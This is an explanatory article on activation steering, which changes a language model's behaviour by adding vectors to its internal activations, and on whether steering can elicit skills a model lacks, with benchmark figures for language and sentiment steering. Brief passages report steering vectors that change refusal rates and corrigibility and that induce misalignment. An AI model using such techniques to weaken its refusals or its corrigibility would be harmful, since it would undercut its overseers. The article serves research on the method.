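# How a model's competence limits what activation steering can elicit

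## What activation steering is and what counts as competence

Activation steering is a family of techniques that change how a large language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Steering doesn't change a model's weights (the billions of parameters set by training), so it takes little compute to apply and is easy to undo. Since 2023, researchers have used it to make models more or less flattering, more truthful or quicker to refuse requests, and to make them answer in another language. It often works but also often fails. One natural explanation for the failures is that steering can change how a model answers but cannot supply the knowledge and skill it needs to answer well in that way.

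Swahili shows why this explanation is attractive and why it needs care. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) uses 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages to measure how well steering makes a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. One of the models in the study is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta. When the researchers steered it towards French, 98.2% of its answers came out in French. When they steered it towards Swahili, only 51.7% came out in Swahili, and a second language model, which graded the whole set for relevance and coherence, gave it 48 out of 100. It is tempting to conclude that Llama does not know enough Swahili. Yet a plain instruction to respond in Swahili, with no steering at all, produced Swahili 95.8% of the time and a relevance score of 74.5. The same kind of instruction for French scored 95.5. So Llama does seem to write Swahili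 worse than French, but a good deal better than it did under steering. (The grader is a small model too, and part of the gap between the languages may lie in its own Swahili.)

### Making and using a steering vector

A language model processes and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The list passes through a stack of layers (32 in this model), and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, and repeats the process on the longer text. The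 numbers in the residual stream are activations, which change with the text while the model's weights stay the same.

The commonest recipe for a steering vector, difference-in-means, starts from two collections of text, one with the property the researcher wants and one without it. The researcher runs both through the model, records the residual stream h at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

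v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

If the collections differ only in the property, everything else they contain should roughly cancel, and v points from "without" to "with". To steer, the researcher lets the model run as usual and, at the chosen layer, replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

usually at every token. The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the property. For its language vectors, *CLaS-Bench* averaged activations over ten million tokens per language, shrank each difference to length one, and added it at layer 20 with α = 5. Strengths from different studies are seldom comparable, because researchers scale v differently. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, for example, multiplies a direction of length one by the average distance between two languages along it, so that α = 1 shifts a typical English activation about as far along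 that direction as typical Chinese text lies. Why so crude an operation works at all remains unclear, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) concedes.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only a pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, took the difference in activations, and added it to the model's activations near the start of the text "I hate you because". The model had continued this text with an insult before steering, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They also tested a vector for weddings on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions turned to weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. However, they could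 not find a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write French.

A vector from a single pair reflects details specific to that pair, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the answer letter that matches a behaviour such as flattery and once with the letter that matches its opposite. The researchers recorded the activations at the letter, subtracted within each pair and averaged the differences, which is equivalent to subtracting one average from the other. They then added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Most later work on steering uses this method, called contrastive activation addition, or compares other methods with it.

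Two older ways to change what a model does are prompting, which changes its input, and fine-tuning, which changes its weights by training it further on new examples. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe fine-tuning as reshaping the landscape that the model moves through, prompting as changing where it starts, and steering as deflecting it on the way. The methods can also be combined. Panickssery and colleagues asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 about corrigibility, its willingness to let its developers change it. The model gave the corrigible answer a probability of 0.57 by default, 0.79 with an instruction to be corrigible, 0.83 with the steering vector, and 0.93 with both. For refusing requests, the instruction alone produced the highest probability, 0.95.

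The Swahili case depends more on how much outside information each method can add. A prompt can supply new facts, such as a Swahili grammar, and fine-tuning can write new knowledge into the weights. A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B is 4,096 numbers, computed from the model's own activations and identical at every token, and it is hard to see how it could hold a vocabulary. This is a reason to expect, even before any experiment, that steering depends on what the model already knows. It isn't proof, because a small change to the activations can have large effects in later layers.

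### Mode, content and competence

A mode is a property that holds throughout an answer, such as its language, its persona, its honesty or its habit of working step by step. Content is the knowledge and skill needed to produce a good answer in that mode. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) draws a similar distinction from experiments with many behaviours. Its vectors shifted traits such as neuroticism easily, while a vector for Marie Curie appeared to change the style of the answers without bringing out facts about her life. The distinction is less clear for some modes. Writing in Swahili requires knowing some Swahili, so that mode already includes some content, whereas sounding neurotic requires no particular knowledge.

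Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. A student who knows the material, for example, may still fail the exam out of nerves. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Nobody can observe ideal conditions, so a usable definition needs a measurable substitute. One is the best known elicitation, where elicitation is any means of getting a model to show a competence. Competence then means what a model can do under the best known elicitation, even if it doesn't do it by default. Every measurement of competence in this sense is a lower bound, since a better prompt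 may later raise it.

A model may show a competence by default, as Llama does when it answers a French question in French. It may also have a competence without showing it, either because nobody has asked in the right way or because training or instructions make it hold back, in which case the competence is usually called a hidden capability. Or it may lack the competence, so that only further training would produce it. A model that isn't showing a competence can look exactly like one that lacks it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 as base models, which are trained only to predict text. Asked for bare answers to school arithmetic problems, the small model got 5.8% right and the large one 3.0%. When prompted to reason step by step, they got 13.3% and 66.6%. Steering gave nearly the same split, 9.5% and 60.1%. The large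 model could therefore already do arithmetic that the small one mostly could not, even though its bare answers didn't show it.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that steering, like prompting, can elicit a latent capability but cannot introduce an absent one. The arithmetic results fit this conclusion well, but the researchers define a capability as latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and as absent if it requires training. Steering therefore elicits only latent capabilities by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. To make the claim testable, competence has to be measured by something other than the steering vector being tested.

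### Three claims and the comparison that tests them

People often combine the claim that steering works only if the model already has the competence with two other ideas that do not follow from it.

1. Competence is necessary. If a model lacks the content that a mode requires, no steering vector will make it answer well in that mode.
2. Competence is sufficient. If the model has the content, a steering vector made in the ordinary way will bring it out.
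3. Success rises with competence. Across models, languages or tasks, the more competent the model is, the better steering works.

The necessity claim could be true and the sufficiency claim false. Steering would then never produce a skill the model lacks, but could often fail to elicit one it has. The claim that success rises with competence could hold as a rough trend even if both of the other claims had exceptions.

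All three call for comparing the steered model with the same model, on the same questions, under the best prompt available or after light fine-tuning. "Light" means enough training to establish the mode but not enough to teach the content. Panickssery and colleagues' fine-tuning, on 1,000 examples, took ten minutes on two graphics processors. There is no sharp boundary between eliciting a skill and teaching it. This is also true of prompts, which should not give the model the answers. A good experiment also tests a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, to check that the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations. In one of Srivastav's tests, on a small Qwen model from Alibaba, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese with the language vector, compared with 2.7% with the random vector.

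*CLaS-Bench* contains most of such a comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, without the fine-tuning. Four of its target languages, with the instruction written in English:

| Target language | Answers in it, steered | Relevance, steered | Answers in it, prompted | Relevance, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2% | 94.8 | 51.3% | 95.5 |
| Swahili | 51.7% | 48.0 | 95.8% | 74.5 |
| Maltese | 8.7% | 72.9 | 94.8% | 53.8 |
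| Tibetan | 4.5% | 79.1 | 64.6% | 22.6 |

The steered relevance scores for Maltese and Tibetan are misleading. The grader was told to ignore which language an answer was in, so the scores mostly reflect sensible answers that stayed in the original language.

Maltese fits the sufficiency claim poorly, because the model can write middling Maltese when asked but almost never did when steered. Tibetan fits the necessity claim, since the model writes it badly when asked and hardly at all when steered. The four languages rank in the same order on prompted relevance and steering success, as the third claim predicts, but the two rankings no longer match once Georgian and Kazakh are added. Georgian scores higher than Kazakh on prompted relevance (71.2 versus 55.3), but steering produced it less often (21.3% of the time versus 32.3%).

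A steered model that beat every other form of elicitation would count against the necessity claim. Balasubramanian and colleagues found something close to this when they steered the base version of Qwen3-14B to 71.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 61.1% for step-by-step prompting and 67.8% for the fully post-trained version of the model. Because the vector came from a smaller model of the same family, it is more likely that the prompt and the extra training each left some of the larger model's ability unused than that steering added a skill.

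### Why a failure of steering alone proves nothing

When steering fails, the model may lack the competence, the vector may not reach a competence the model has, or the vector may damage that competence. A bad answer looks much the same in each case, and researchers have plenty of evidence that vectors can fail to reach a competence that is there. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) finds that success depends strongly on which activations go into the vector. Activations from the point where the model is about to act tend to work better than those from where the target appears in the text. Srivastav found that the best layer varies with the model, the pair of languages and the direction between them. A fixed strength can be too weak for one input and too strong for another, so *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict from a model's internal state whether an attempt will succeed.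 *CLaS-Bench* used one layer and one strength for all 32 languages, and Swahili might well have done better with its own settings.

Damage from steering is just as common. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 models gave stable output at steering strengths from 25 to 100. Llama 3.1 models, steered at strengths from 1 to 4, often collapsed into repetition or silence towards the upper end. That silence doesn't show that Llama lacked the ability to produce language. Steering can also cause subtler damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports vectors that passed checks on a chosen set of abilities but still degraded abilities outside it.

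Prompting can fail as well. *CLaS-Bench* asked Llama questions in other languages and instructed it to respond in English, but only 3.7% of the answers were in English. That figure plainly doesn't measure how well Llama knows English. Millière and Rathkopf use the term auxiliary oversight for the mistake of assuming that failure on a test always shows a lack of the ability tested, when some other condition may have caused it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) similarly points out that a model may answer badly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, yet still assign the grammatical one a higher probability. So even for Tibetan, where the steering vector and the instruction both did poorly, missing competence is the most likely explanation but not the only one. Comparing the probabilities Llama assigns to well-formed and garbled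 Tibetan sentences might reveal knowledge that neither method elicited.

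## How a steering vector turns into behaviour

A language model picks each token from a list of probabilities, so a steering vector can change behaviour only by changing that list. It does so along two routes. On the direct route, a vector that enters the residual stream at layer 20 is still there when the last layer finishes, since layers only add to the stream. The indirect route runs through the layers in between, which now compute from an altered stream and so add different things to it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write both routes into one formula:

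logits = W · N(h + αv + R(α))

Logits are the raw scores the model turns into probabilities. In the formula, h + αv is the steered stream, and R(α) is everything the later layers add while the vector is present. N rescales the sum to a standard size. W, the output matrix, has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying that token's row with the rescaled sum, number by number, and adding up the products.

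### The direct route in numbers

If the vector doesn't change what the later layers add and the rescaling has no effect, steering changes each token's logit by α times the dot product of v and the token's row in the unembedding matrix. This amount is the same for every prompt. Adding c to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^c, and the model then scales all the weights to sum to 100%.

Partway through an English text, a model might give French tokens 1% of the probability in total. If steering adds 7 to the logit of every French token and leaves the other logits unchanged, the odds of a French token are multiplied by e^7, or about 1,097. They rise from 1 to 99 to about 11 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%. The odds of French tokens relative to one another don't change, because steering multiplies them all by the same factor. The table shows how this affects the probability of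 the right word, and how weaker or stronger steering would change the result.

| | No steering | Adding 5 | Adding 7 | Adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All French tokens | 1% | 60% | 92% | 99.6% |
| Right word, with 80% of the French share | 0.8% | 48% | 73% | 80% |
| Right word, with 10% of the French share | 0.1% | 6% | 9% | 10% |

If the right word was already the most probable French word, steering makes it the likely next word. If it had only a tenth of the probability assigned to French words, a wrong French word will usually appear, and stronger steering cannot raise the right word's probability above 10%. In this example, the vector shifts the output into French, while the model's own weights, applied to the prompt, determine which French words are most likely.

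Real models follow this arithmetic closely when the answer is one of two words. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether it would say things typical of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Within a moderate range, each step in steering strength added a constant to the log-odds of the answer that fits the persona, so the probability of that answer followed an S-shaped curve. Worked examples in the prompt also added to the log-odds, and a formula with both terms predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers interpret steering as changing the model's prior belief and examples as supplying evidence. However, they chose tasks that they expected the model to do almost perfectly after at most 128 examples, so the experiment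 describes how steering acts on an existing competence and can't show what happens without one.

### What the later layers do with the vector

The French example leaves out R(α), which includes much of what a model can do with a signal such as "French". A vector added at layer 20 of 32 still passes through twelve more layers. If those layers have learned to turn the idea of a cat into "chat" in a French context, the vector may trigger that step and move "chat" from low among the French words to the top. The 10% ceiling in the example therefore applies only to the direct route. Steering can exceed it when the later layers contain the skill, but the vector has little to trigger if they lack it, as may be the case with Llama's Tibetan.

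A steering vector affects behaviour indirectly. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a vector in the residual stream alters everything a layer works from: the queries and keys that attention uses to select earlier tokens, the values it copies from them, and the input to the feed-forward network. In a case study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that the vector works mainly through the values and the feed-forward networks, and hardly at all through the queries and keys.

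*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector for better reasoning improved accuracy more when added at the second-to-last layer than at the last. At the last layer, the vector can only favour certain tokens directly. When it is added one layer earlier, the last layer can still convert it into something more useful. Later layers don't always do this. For instance, a base model can contain a direction for backtracking in its reasoning without using it.

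### Measuring what a vector can reach

If success depends on what the later layers do, the stream partway through the model might show whether steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) examines the stream with two measures. Linear accuracy is how often the top token is the right answer when the model's final rescaling and output matrix are applied to the stream at an intermediate layer. Probe accuracy is the same measure, taken after a small neural network that Billa trained for the purpose has corrected the stream. Because its corrections can be non-linear, the network can recover answers that are present in a form the output matrix cannot use. All the prompts have one-token answers, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,".

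Together the two measures define three regimes:

- The concept is absent. Probe accuracy is low, and Billa expects every steering method to fail.
- The concept is present but not aligned with the output. Probe accuracy is high and linear accuracy is low. A difference-in-means vector fails here, though a non-linear method might succeed.
- The concept is aligned with the output. Linear accuracy is high, and a difference-in-means vector works.

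In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the probe could complete 91% of the sequences from the stream at layer 5, but linear accuracy stayed at zero until layer 18. Steering at the middle layer, a common rule of thumb, had no effect on these prompts. Steering can also have little effect at a layer where a straight line separates the two groups of activations. A simple linear classifier could tell them apart with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the probability of the target answer by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 at the best layer for steering.

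Billa tested whether linear accuracy predicts which concepts respond to steering. Billa wrote families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia, keeping the number of prompts and their wording as similar as possible. For each family, Billa made a vector for one answer, added it on prompts that call for the other, and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. Across 24 families, the rank correlation between peak linear accuracy and the largest rise was 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. On Llama 3.1 8B, the continent family had a linear accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points.

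Part of this correlation comes from families that score zero on both measures. When Billa left out families with a linear accuracy of 0.1 or less, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stayed at 0.84 or above on the Qwen and Llama models. Odd and even numbers were an exception to the correlation. They had a moderate linear accuracy, but their vector favoured thousands of unrelated tokens over the target word, and steering had almost no effect. Another exception was "she", whose vector had little room to help because the model already gave that word a probability of about 40%.

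Billa also split linear accuracy by whether Gemma 2 2B got the answer right in the end:

| Prompts | Model's own answers correct | Best linear accuracy | Best probe accuracy | Linear accuracy where the model is right | Linear accuracy where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 77.8% | 71.1% | 95.4% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic | 65.7% | 68.6% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 17.2% |
| Word changes | 62.3% | 51.2% | 64.7% | 76.2% | 9.9% |
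| Analogies | 71.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% | 62.1% | 3.0% |
| Geography | 60.1% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 46.6% | 0.9% |

The last column looks like strong support for the claim that competence is necessary: where the model gets the answer wrong, the right answer is almost never within reach of a vector. It is weaker support than it looks. Linear accuracy takes its reading in the same way as the model produces its final answer, so close to the last layer it is bound to be low wherever that answer is wrong. (The 17.2% for arithmetic seems to come from sums where the right answer was briefly on top and a later layer displaced it.)

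The steering experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the target is always the wrong answer to the prompt, so it never tests whether a vector can correct a mistake. In a separate demonstration, a vector made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Success here means moving a model between answers it can already give, which is closer to changing a mode than to eliciting a skill. The experiment is also restricted to single tokens, whereas a paragraph of Swahili takes many, each of which has to fit the ones before it. Billa leaves systematic tests on longer answers to future work.

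### Why too much strength ruins the output

At high enough strength, almost any steering vector makes the model's output incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that only 20% of answers from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at a strength of 3, and 1% at a strength of 5. The incoherent answers were often just repeated markers.

Some of the damage comes from the rescaling step, N, which brings the stream to a standard size before the output matrix applies. A larger αv therefore reduces the contribution of everything else. If the rest of the stream has length 10 and the vector has length 1 and is at right angles to it, the rest of the stream keeps about 71% of its influence on the logits at a strength of 10. At a strength of 100 it keeps about 10%, and a preference of 8 to 1 for the right French word over a wrong one shrinks to about 1.2 to 1, even if the vector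 favours both words equally. The model's knowledge is still in its weights, but it hardly affects the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large strength, the logits depend only on the vector and not on the prompt.

Real vectors also raise the logits of some words more than others. If one common French word's logit rises by 8.4 while those of the other promoted words rise by 7, its odds against each of them are multiplied by about 4. At five times the strength, the factor is about 1,097, and the model writes that word over and over. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show for a simplified model that as strength grows, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, while the probability of a few keeps rising. They found the same pattern in real language models. At a very high strength, the most likely next tokens under a vector for joy included "happiness",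 "ecstatic" and "laughter".

A third problem is that the later layers were trained only on the activations that earlier layers normally produce, which fill a small part of the space of possible activations. Strong steering pushes the stream outside that part, where the later layers may work badly. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical account on this idea. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the target property and one without. Preference is how much more probable the answer with the property is under the model, and it tracks the mode. Utility is the combined probability of the two answers, and it tracks the ability to do the task at all.

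In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose linearly on a log-odds scale at low steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Curves that depend on the distance from familiar activations fitted both patterns closely. The utility score is rather crude, since a good answer in different words counts as a loss. Xu and colleagues also assume that preference and utility are independent, which is more plausible for a personality trait than for a language, where mode and content overlap.

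A well-trained model already predicts ordinary text about as well as it can, so even weak steering with a fixed vector makes its predictions worse on average. While the steering is weak, this harm grows with the square of its strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed this on a million tokens of web text. However, an average over ordinary text can hide gains on a particular task.

Researchers look for a steering strength that changes the behaviour but leaves the text readable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the highest strength that kept an incoherence score at or below 10%. Standard tests are a poor guide to that limit, because a steered model can do well on a knowledge test and still write poor answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that losses of coherence in Qwen2.5-7B did not follow from declines in knowledge or fluency, and that they began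 sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one.

### Do the predictors measure competence or geometry?

Steering also fails on many inputs at strengths that do not degrade the text. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions, each set about one behaviour or trait. The vector lowered the probability of the answer it was meant to raise in about a third of cases, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. A vector that only raises the probability of the letter A would do this whenever the target answer was B, and the later layers may also respond differently to different questions. The smooth curves in *Belief Dynamics* are averages, so they do not show these reversals.

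Two properties of the training examples predicted how well steering worked on a set. For directional agreement, Braun checked how closely the differences within the pairs of examples pointed the same way as their average, the steering vector. For separability, Braun placed all the activations along the steering vector and compared the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(½(variance₁ + variance₂))

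Sets with high agreement and a high d′ had larger effects and fewer reversals. Rewriting the training prompts with instructions or worked examples produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, but the same behaviours remained easy or hard to steer. Braun concludes that steering's success depends on how the model represents a behaviour, because a single direction captures some behaviours well and others badly. The evidence is correlational and comes only from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

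*When is Your LLM Steerable?* extends the search for predictors to free text. The researchers steered three small models towards 150 concepts and had a language model label 1.4 million outputs as under-steered, successful or over-steered. Across all the strengths they tried, including many too weak or too strong, between 11% and 23% of the outputs were successful. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the steered model's internal states during the first few tokens of each answer. On concepts that were not in its training data, the classifier scored about 0.7 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight. The most useful predictors were how closely the steered activations, and the change that steering had made to them, aligned with the direction of the vector.

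Such clues are geometric, and neither study compared them with what the model could do on the same concepts under a good prompt. Competence probably varied little among Braun's questions, since picking one of two options takes no special skill. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steering did worst on surface features such as emojis and capital letters, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for concepts such as asking a clarifying question. All three models can presumably write in capitals when asked, so a lack of competence is unlikely to explain the low rates.

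Billa's linear accuracy depends on both competence and geometry. It is zero if the model doesn't know the answer, or if the residual stream holds the answer in a form the output matrix cannot use. The probe should separate these cases, but it may learn some answers itself. On geography it got every answer right, while Gemma got 60.1%. Either Gemma holds many facts that it fails to output, or the probe learned some of them in training, since it has about 2.4 million weights and was trained on four-fifths of the prompts. Linear accuracy in a small Qwen model also predicted the effect of steering in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so it must partly reflect the concept and not just one model's competence.

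Billa attributes between 30% and 90% of failures to missing knowledge in the three families with enough data. But Billa infers that knowledge is missing when the activation lies on the wrong side of the steering vector, which is another geometric fact. Better prompts or light fine-tuning on the same questions would show whether the knowledge was really missing.

One result from Xu and colleagues separates the two explanations. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, a difference-in-means vector raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that matched the trait from 50% to 53%. Vectors optimised on examples and added at the same layer raised it to between 97% and 99%. Such a small addition could hardly have taught the model what a person with the trait would say, so Gemma already had the competence and the difference-in-means vector failed to elicit it.

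## Steering the language a model writes in

Output language is convenient for testing whether steering depends on competence. A program can identify the language of an answer, and researchers can compare steering with simply asking for the same language. Models are also trained on far more text in some languages than in others, so a single model writes some languages fluently and can barely write others.

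### The search for a French vector

In 2023 Turner and colleagues spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French, but found none. They had found vectors for topics such as conspiracy theories in minutes. The prompts they tried, the method or the model could have caused the failure.

A reader of their work then tried a much stronger intervention, adding 56 vectors at once. One of the method's developers tested these vectors on GPT-2-XL. At layer 6, they garbled the text and added a few French words. At layer 16, the model began to mention French and write a little of it, and at layer 20 it soon switched to something that looked like French. The developer estimated that the added vectors made up more than 90% of the residual stream at the affected tokens. The effect disappeared at half the strength.

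The reader also tried a wide range of strengths. The weakest vectors did almost nothing. Slightly stronger ones made the text switch in and out of French and include many French-looking names. Over a broad middle range, the model produced strings of words that looked French, many of which do not exist. At the highest strengths, it mostly repeated short words such as "le" and "en".

None of this was coherent French. The developer then noticed that the model's unsteered French wasn't coherent either, and the reader confirmed that GPT-2-XL could not write the language. The vectors had made French-looking words likely, but the model was poor at predicting which French word should come next, as in the earlier logit example, where the right word has only a small share of the French probability.

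The reader moved on to larger open models. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote French that made some sense, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, could write it properly. When the exchange ended, the reader had GPT-J running but was still looking for settings that would reproduce the original "Love" and "Hate" result, and had not yet steered it into French. The episode therefore shows steering failing in a model that lacks the competence, but doesn't show whether it would succeed in one that has it.

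### Steering compared with asking

Later work supplied the other half for French, since Llama 3.1 8B switches to it almost every time. *CLaS-Bench* combines the share of answers in the right language, F, with their relevance, R, in a single score:

S = 2FR / (F + R)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of two parts, so it is low whenever either part is low. Steering with difference-in-means vectors gave Llama an overall score of 84.5, compared with 67.7 for an instruction in English, and steering scored above 90 in 19 of the 32 languages. For the benchmark's second model, Aya Expanse 8B, which is built for multilingual use, the instruction scored higher than steering, at 90.2 compared with 83.1.

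| Target language | Llama, steered | Llama, asked | Aya, steered | Aya, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.6 | 60.4 | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| French | 96.4 | 66.8 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| Thai | 91.2 | 73.4 | 57.9 | 84.6 |
| Danish | 90.1 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 97.9 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 83.8 | 47.4 | 64.6 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 80.3 | 30.9 | 53.9 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 68.7 | 44.4 | 82.5 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 33.5 | 16.7 | 7.8 |

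The scores for asking a model to write in a language depend both on how well it writes the language and on whether it follows the request. Llama scores higher for Swahili than for French only because, when asked for French, it often answers in the language of the question. Aya follows almost every request in the table except the one for Tibetan, so its scores better reflect how well it writes each language.

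Tibetan is the only language in the table where missing competence looks like the main problem. With steering, 4.5% of Llama's answers were in Tibetan, but a model that always answered in the question's language would have reached 3.1%, since one question in 32 was in Tibetan. When asked to write in Tibetan, Llama did so poorly and Aya did worse, with 5.8% of its answers in Tibetan and a relevance of 11.6. Aya's higher score under steering again comes mostly from sensible answers that never switched to Tibetan.

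Llama is much more competent in Georgian, Maltese and Swahili than steering with the vector shows. For example, it answered in Georgian 91.9% of the time when asked to, but only about a fifth of the time when steered. Llama is still weaker in these languages than in French, which may partly explain why steering does badly.

That explanation is much less plausible for Aya's Danish. When asked to write in Danish, the model did so 99.5% of the time with a relevance of 96.3, almost the same as for French, but steering with the Danish vector produced Danish in only 68.8% of answers. The gap for Norwegian is nearly the same. Vectors for related languages point in similar directions, so a Danish vector may sometimes push the model into Norwegian or Swedish, which the benchmark counts as a failure.

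The settings probably contributed too, since the researchers did not tune them for individual languages in either model. A setting that works best overall mainly suits the majority of languages, which in Llama are easy to steer toward. The best strength in Llama also depended on the layer. A strength of 1 was enough in early layers, but much higher strengths were necessary in later ones.

The amount of text available in a language is a poor predictor of how well a model can be steered to write in it. *CLaS-Bench* lists a resource level for each language, with higher numbers for languages that have more data. Kazakh has the same level as Danish and Thai, but Llama's steering score for Kazakh is 42.1, less than half its score for either of the other two. Norwegian has the same low level as Tibetan but scores 88.8. This may be because what a model learns from Danish and Swedish, which are closely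 related to Norwegian, carries over to it more easily than anything carries over to Tibetan.

### When the language is right and the answer is wrong

A vector can also produce the right language but damage the answer. The clearest example in *CLaS-Bench* comes from another steering method, which finds neurons (single units in the model's feed-forward networks) that are active mainly for one language and raises their activity. With this method, 99.5% of Aya's answers were in Swahili, about the same as when the researchers instructed it to answer in Swahili. Aya's Swahili is mediocre at best, but its answers scored 48.0 for relevance under the instruction and only 14.2 under steering.

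Difference-in-means vectors probably do similar damage to Llama's Swahili. About half of the steered answers stayed in other languages. If those were as relevant as the answers steered toward Tibetan, almost none of which switched languages, the answers that did switch to Swahili averaged only about 19 out of 100 for relevance. Llama scored about 75 when the researchers asked for Swahili without steering. The estimate is rough because some of the answers that didn't switch may also have been damaged.

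The same damage occurs in languages that a model commands. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5 2B 200 multiple-choice questions in school science and steered its answers from English into Chinese:

| Condition | Answers that reason in Chinese | Answers with a valid final choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
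| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under moderate steering, the model lost most of its marks on answers that never gave a valid choice. Of the answers that did give one, 92.5% were correct, so the model could do the science while reasoning in Chinese. Under strong steering, it got no answers correct. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the model couldn't do school science in Chinese.

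Srivastav also found that steering towards English is easier than steering away from it. Across all the layers and strengths tested on Llama 3.1 8B, 36.5% of attempts to move from Chinese to English succeeded without heavy repetition, compared with 13.7% in the other direction. For Qwen 3.5 9B the figures were 82.5% and 6.6%. The small Qwen model showed the same asymmetry even though it answered science questions about as accurately in Chinese as in English, so the asymmetry may not be due to the models knowing English best.

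English may instead be the language that models fall back on when their processing is disrupted. When Srivastav removed the language direction from the last layer of the small Qwen model as it wrote Chinese, the share of Chinese characters fell from 89% to about 18%. In steering between Chinese and Spanish, neither language was consistently easier to steer toward.

### Steering sentiment in weaker languages

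Another approach is to steer something other than the language and test whether the same kind of vector works less well in a model's weaker languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) did this with sentiment. (Low-resource languages are those with little digital text.) It covered 11 languages and three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2).

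To make a vector, the researchers took a list of words rated for pleasantness, averaged the model's activations on the very positive words, and subtracted the average for the very negative ones. One version used only English words and another used words from all 11 languages. They added the vector only to neurons that helped distinguish positive words from negative ones, because steering every neuron produced gibberish. Each model then continued 1,000 neutral openings per language, such as "He turned on the computer", once steered towards positive sentiment and once towards negative. An attempt succeeded if the continuation had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the opening.

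With the multilingual vector, Gemma's success rate ranged from 94.3% in English to 27.2% in Sundanese, a language of western Java:

| Language | Success | Right sentiment | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3% | 94.4% | 99.7% |
| German | 90.5% | 91.4% | 98.5% |
| Icelandic | 66.8% | 68.8% | 96.6% |
| Hausa | 58.9% | 64.4% | 90.1% |
| Javanese | 37.9% | 62.7% | 64.5% |
| Sundanese | 27.2% | 63.7% | 46.1% |

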